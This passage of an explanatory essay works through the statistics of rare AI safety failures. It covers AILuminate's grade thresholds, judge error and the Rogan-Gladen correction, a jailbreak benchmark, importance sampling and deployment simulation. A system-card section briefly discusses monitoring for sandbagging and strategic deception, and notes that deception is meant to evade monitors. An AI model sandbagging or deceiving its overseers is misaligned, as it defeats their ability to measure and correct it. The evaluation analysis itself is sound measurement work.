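| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Responses | Prompt, model, definition of harm | Large-sample normal theory |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Artificial prompts, and responses for the two commercial models | Prompt formula, model, failure threshold | No interval; four cases compared with direct sampling |
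| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Stories | Prompt, model, measurement | Bootstrap; the rarest estimates can't be checked directly |
| Tail-influence sampling (Bourigault and colleagues) | Outcome of each step | Workflow, starting point, set of possible steps | Main results report squared error, not coverage |
| Direct sampling (Nazeri and colleagues) | Responses | Prompt, model, judge | Clopper-Pearson; at least 95% by construction |
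| Search for harmful responses (Nazeri and colleagues) | Nothing in the bound itself | Prompt, model, judge | Lower bound only; always holds if the judge is right |

Better sampling of responses to a fixed prompt can't remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of 1% and the rest have a probability of zero, so the average is 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who measured all 313 prompts in a random sample perfectly would still have a 4.3% chance (0.99^313) of including none of the risky ones and reporting zero. The estimated average would have a relative standard error of √(0.99/(0.01 × 313)) = 56%, and only sampling more prompts could reduce it.

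## A safety grade that requires fewer than 1 violation in 1,000

Messing's study of judge models, described in the first section, took its items from AILuminate, a benchmark that turns failure rates into safety grades for chatbots. A system earns the top grade, Excellent, only if fewer than 0.1% of its responses break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, estimates that rate by direct sampling and uses an automatic judge to score the responses, so sampling error and judge error both affect the grade.

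### How AILuminate assigns grades

The prompts are meant to draw out harmful responses in 12 hazard categories. Five are physical (violence, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons), and five are non-physical (hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crime). The other two, sexual content and specialized advice such as medical or legal guidance, depend on context. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 12,000 private prompts per language, or 1,000 per hazard. Another 12,000 prompts are public, for practice.

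A group of language models labels each response as violating or non-violating, and people check a small share of the labels. The percentage of violating responses determines the grade:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
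| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse score as the reference rate. It grades each hazard on the same scale as the whole test.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's technical paper, gives the top threshold as "≤ 0.1%" in one column of a table and "<0.1%" in the next. The difference matters for a single hazard, because one violation in 1,000 prompts is exactly 0.1% and meets only the first threshold.

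None of the 15 systems in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* earned Excellent, so the question is still hypothetical for them. Four earned Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

### What a threshold of 0.1% demands

MLCommons compares the observed violation rate with the threshold and requires no margin for sampling error, so a system whose true rate is twice the limit can earn the top grade by luck. The table uses the "at most 0.1%" version of the rule and assumes independent prompts and a judge that makes no errors. The 1,200-prompt row is for the baseline test in MLCommons' newer jailbreak benchmark, which has the same threshold.

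| Prompts | Violations allowed | Chance of Excellent, true rate 0.1% | Chance of Excellent, true rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one hazard) | 1 | 73.6% | 40.6% |
| 1,200 (jailbreak baseline) | 1 | 66.3% | 30.8% |
| 12,000 (whole test) | 12 | 57.6% | 0.5% |

For one hazard, the 40.6% is the chance of no violations (0.998^1,000 = 13.5%) plus the chance of exactly one (27.1%). The stricter "less than 0.1%" version allows no violations, so the chance falls to 13.5%. The overall grade is much more reliable than the hazard grades, although a system with a true rate of 0.15% would still earn Excellent about 9% of the time.

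Showing with 95% confidence that a violation rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 independent prompts without a violation (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, the exact form of the rule of three). Zero violations in 1,000 prompts shows only that the rate is below about 0.3%, so no result on a single hazard's 1,000 prompts can establish that the system deserves Excellent for that hazard.

The full 12,000 prompts are enough if the evaluator allows fewer violations. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of six or fewer violations is 4.6%, and the chance of seven or fewer is 8.9%, so a 95% standard would set the limit at six instead of 12. That limit would fail some good systems. A system with a true rate of 0.05% would meet it only 61% of the time.

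These figures assume the prompts are independent, but suppliers could write some as variants of an original prompt, which would reduce the effective sample size. Ghosh and colleagues include a questionnaire about ways the benchmark could fail. One entry is having too few prompts to identify rare critical events, and one of the listed remedies is to tell users that such events are outside the benchmark's scope.

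### The worst of 12 hazards

Suppose a system's true violation rate is 0.1% for every hazard. Each set of 1,000 prompts then produces one violation on average, but the highest of the 12 counts averages 2.9, an observed rate of 0.29%. The 2.9 figure is the sum of 1 − F(k)^12 over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where F(k) is the chance that one hazard has at most k violations. At least one hazard shows three or more violations 63% of the time. The worst observed rate therefore overstates the worst true rate on average, and a developer could spend months repairing an apparent weakness that came from the choice of prompts.

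The best results mislead in the opposite direction. If the true rate is 0.3% for each of the 12 hazards, there is a 46% chance that at least one has no violations (1 − (1 − 0.997^1,000)^12). A reader who picks that hazard and calculates an ordinary 95% upper bound gets 0.299%, just below the true rate.

If each of 12 independent bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^12, or 54%. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the 12 hazards. This raises the upper bound for a hazard with no violations from 0.30% to 0.55% (1 − (0.05/12)^(1/1,000)). After this correction, all 12 bounds are right at least 95% of the time, so a reader can safely pick any of them after seeing the results.

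An upper bound on the worst true rate doesn't need the correction. The evaluator can calculate 12 ordinary 95% upper bounds, one per hazard, and report the highest. The highest bound is at least as high as the bound for the truly worst hazard, which has a 95% chance of covering that hazard's true rate. Showing that every hazard is below 0.1% this way would take 2,995 prompts per hazard with no violations, or 35,940 in total, about three times as many as in the official test.

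### A judge that flags 1% of harmless responses

So far we have assumed that the judge makes no errors. Ghosh and colleagues report that the judge was the largest source of error they observed. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless responses. They use both kinds of error to calculate an error band for each score, and warn that the band can span several grades.

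Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, it flags

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

of all responses. In a test of 12,000 prompts, that is about 131 flags, of which only 11 are real violations. Even a system that never breaks the rules would average 120 flags, ten times the limit for Excellent. With such a judge, the grade would be practically unattainable.

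MLCommons tells users that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements. More prompts reduce random variation in the share of responses that are falsely flagged, but not the average share. With 120,000 prompts, the perfectly safe system would still average 1,200 false flags, or 1%.

Ghosh and colleagues make a better argument for the lower grades. They argue that the reference system's score has the same bias, so much of the effect cancels. This doesn't apply to Excellent, because its threshold doesn't depend on the reference system. Even for the other grades, the errors don't cancel completely. If a system's true rate is 0.5% and the reference system's is 2%, the ratio is 0.25 and the correct grade is Very Good. With the judge above, the measured rates are 1.445% and 2.78%, so the ratio rises to 0.52 and the grade drops to Good.

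### Correcting for the judge

If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the true rate can be recovered. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (q − f) / (s − f)

Here q is the share of responses the judge flags, f is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags, and s is the share of violations it catches. In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) gives back 0.001, or 0.1%.

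The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. The evaluator is subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and both are usually estimates. If people label m₀ harmless responses and m₁ violations to measure f and s, the variance of the corrected rate p is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The first term comes from the test prompts and the other two from the labelled responses. For 12,000 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%:

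| Judge | Standard error, percentage points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.029 | ±0.06 |
| Imperfect, with exactly known error rates | 0.106 | ±0.21 |
| Imperfect, with f estimated from 1,000 harmless responses | 0.369 | ±0.72 |

The last row treats s as known because its term is negligible when violations are this rare. Even with perfect knowledge of the judge, the margin is twice the threshold.

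Having people review every flagged response would be more efficient. In the example, they would read about 131 responses and discard 120 false alarms. The corrected count would still omit the violations the judge missed. The questionnaire in the technical paper lists this remedy and marks it as not adopted. According to the questionnaire, the judge also reliably achieves a low rate of false flags, which contradicts the paper's main text.

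### The jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons used a less accurate judge for its jailbreak benchmark, which tests the same kinds of prompts with and without techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 921 labelled items, the judge missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless responses. None of the 39 text systems earned Excellent on the baseline prompts, which don't use jailbreak techniques. If those error rates applied to the baseline, a perfectly safe system would have had a measured violation rate of about 30%.

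But they can't apply there. The results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, puts the boundary for Very Good at 7.7%. That is half the reference rate, so the reference system's measured rate was about 15.4%, well below the judge's supposed false-flag rate of 29.7%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would then give a rate of (0.154 − 0.297)/(0.829 − 0.297) = −27%, which is impossible.

The likely reason is that Goel and colleagues measured the error rates on items altered with jailbreak techniques, which are probably harder to judge than responses to ordinary prompts. An evaluator therefore needs to measure a judge's errors on the same kind of responses it will score. MLCommons describes this version as a draft and warns in its Q&A that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

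### Five-Nines and deployment simulation

Direct sampling requires more trials as the failure rate to be demonstrated gets lower. Showing "five-nines" reliability, a failure rate below 0.001%, takes 299,572 trials without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause failures.

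The test inputs come from templates based on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with parameters that can vary. A small subset of the possible inputs accounts for most failures. The cross-entropy method finds that subset by repeatedly sampling inputs, identifying failures and shifting the sampling towards similar inputs. Importance-sampling weights then recover the failure rate under uniform sampling.

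Suppose 1% of inputs fail 0.1% of the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Taking half the samples from the risky 1% would raise the expected number of failures in 10,000 samples from 0.1 to 5 and cut the variance of the estimate by a factor of 50.

Across three models, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer responses than with uniform sampling. They also found that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks could have very different estimated failure rates. But maths problems have checkable answers, and the templates define exactly which inputs are possible. AILuminate has neither advantage, and the search could still miss a group of risky inputs.

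OpenAI's deployment simulation addresses a different weakness, the gap between test prompts and real use. Almost all of AILuminate's prompts are attempts to elicit something harmful. If one user message in 1,000 were such an attempt and a system failed on 0.1% of those attempts, the failures would make up only one in a million of its responses. Williams and colleagues instead have the new model write the next response in real conversations from an earlier deployment, so the failure rate reflects realistic use. Outside researchers can do something similar with public chat datasets, because Williams and colleagues found that simulations based on them were still informative about production failure rates.

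This is still direct sampling, so it has the usual problem with rare events, as Eshra and colleagues point out. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that the method can't reliably identify behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

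Deployment simulation uses realistic conversations but needs an enormous number of them to measure rare failures. The Five-Nines method needs far fewer samples, but it works only for inputs that a template can generate.

### A rate below 0.01% in a system card

Developers also make claims about rare failures in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Anthropic reports in its card for Mythos 5.1 that one class of unwanted behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The behaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own.

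As a description of those completions, the figure needs no confidence interval. As a prediction for future use, its strength depends on how many completions Anthropic monitored and how many instances it found:

| Instances found | Completions needed to show a rate below 0.01% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 10 | about 170,000 |
| 100 | about 1.18 million |

With ten instances, for example, the observed rate is below 0.01% with more than 100,000 completions, but the upper bound doesn't fall below 0.01% until about 170,000. The calculation also assumes that completions are independent, so more would be needed if many of them came from the same long task.

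The bound on a violation rate also depends on how many violations the monitor misses. According to the card, monitoring found no cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. If a monitor checked a million independent completions and found no cases, the rate of detectable cases would be below about 3 in a million. If the monitor caught only half of all cases, the bound on the true rate would double to about 6 in a million. Deception is meant to go undetected, so a monitor may catch only a small share of it, and that share is difficult to measure without known examples.

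### Comparison or certification

MLCommons can answer much of this criticism by saying that its grades are for comparison. Its terms of service say that the benchmark is meant to show relative safety and does not guarantee that any system is safe. MLCommons also tells users not to rely on the benchmark alone. System cards often make comparisons too. In its card for Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports that the model gave fewer failed and borderline responses on election integrity than Opus 4.8.

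This is a good defence of the middle grades. When violations are common, a few thousand prompts can separate two systems, and using the same judge for both removes some of the bias. If two systems have observed violation rates of 15% and 20% on 1,200 prompts each, the difference is about 3.2 standard errors, assuming the results are independent.

The defence is much weaker for rare failures, because comparing systems on them also takes a lot of data. Two systems with true violation rates of 0.05% and 0.1% would average 6 and 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. That difference is only 6/√18 = 1.4 standard errors, too small to separate the systems reliably. The Excellent grade also depends on an absolute rate, not on a comparison with other systems.

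MLCommons also encourages people to use the grades for decisions. Ghosh and colleagues say the single overall grade should help non-technical users decide, for example, whether to buy or release a system. In the benchmark's questions and answers, MLCommons describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot. In February, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme that would turn benchmark results into a risk label for procurement and corporate governance. Buyers could reasonably read such a label as a certificate, so it should show the confidence bound as well as the grade.

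Some evaluators already report bounds. The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* describes C3LLM, a framework that samples multi-turn conversations from a defined set and gives Clopper-Pearson limits for the share that produce a catastrophic response. For one kind of cybercrime conversation, DeepSeek-R1's lower limit was above 70%. Establishing a high failure rate takes far less data than establishing a very low one. Ten harmful responses in ten independent conversations show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 74% (0.05^(1/10)), but showing that it is below 0.1% takes at least 2,995 conversations.
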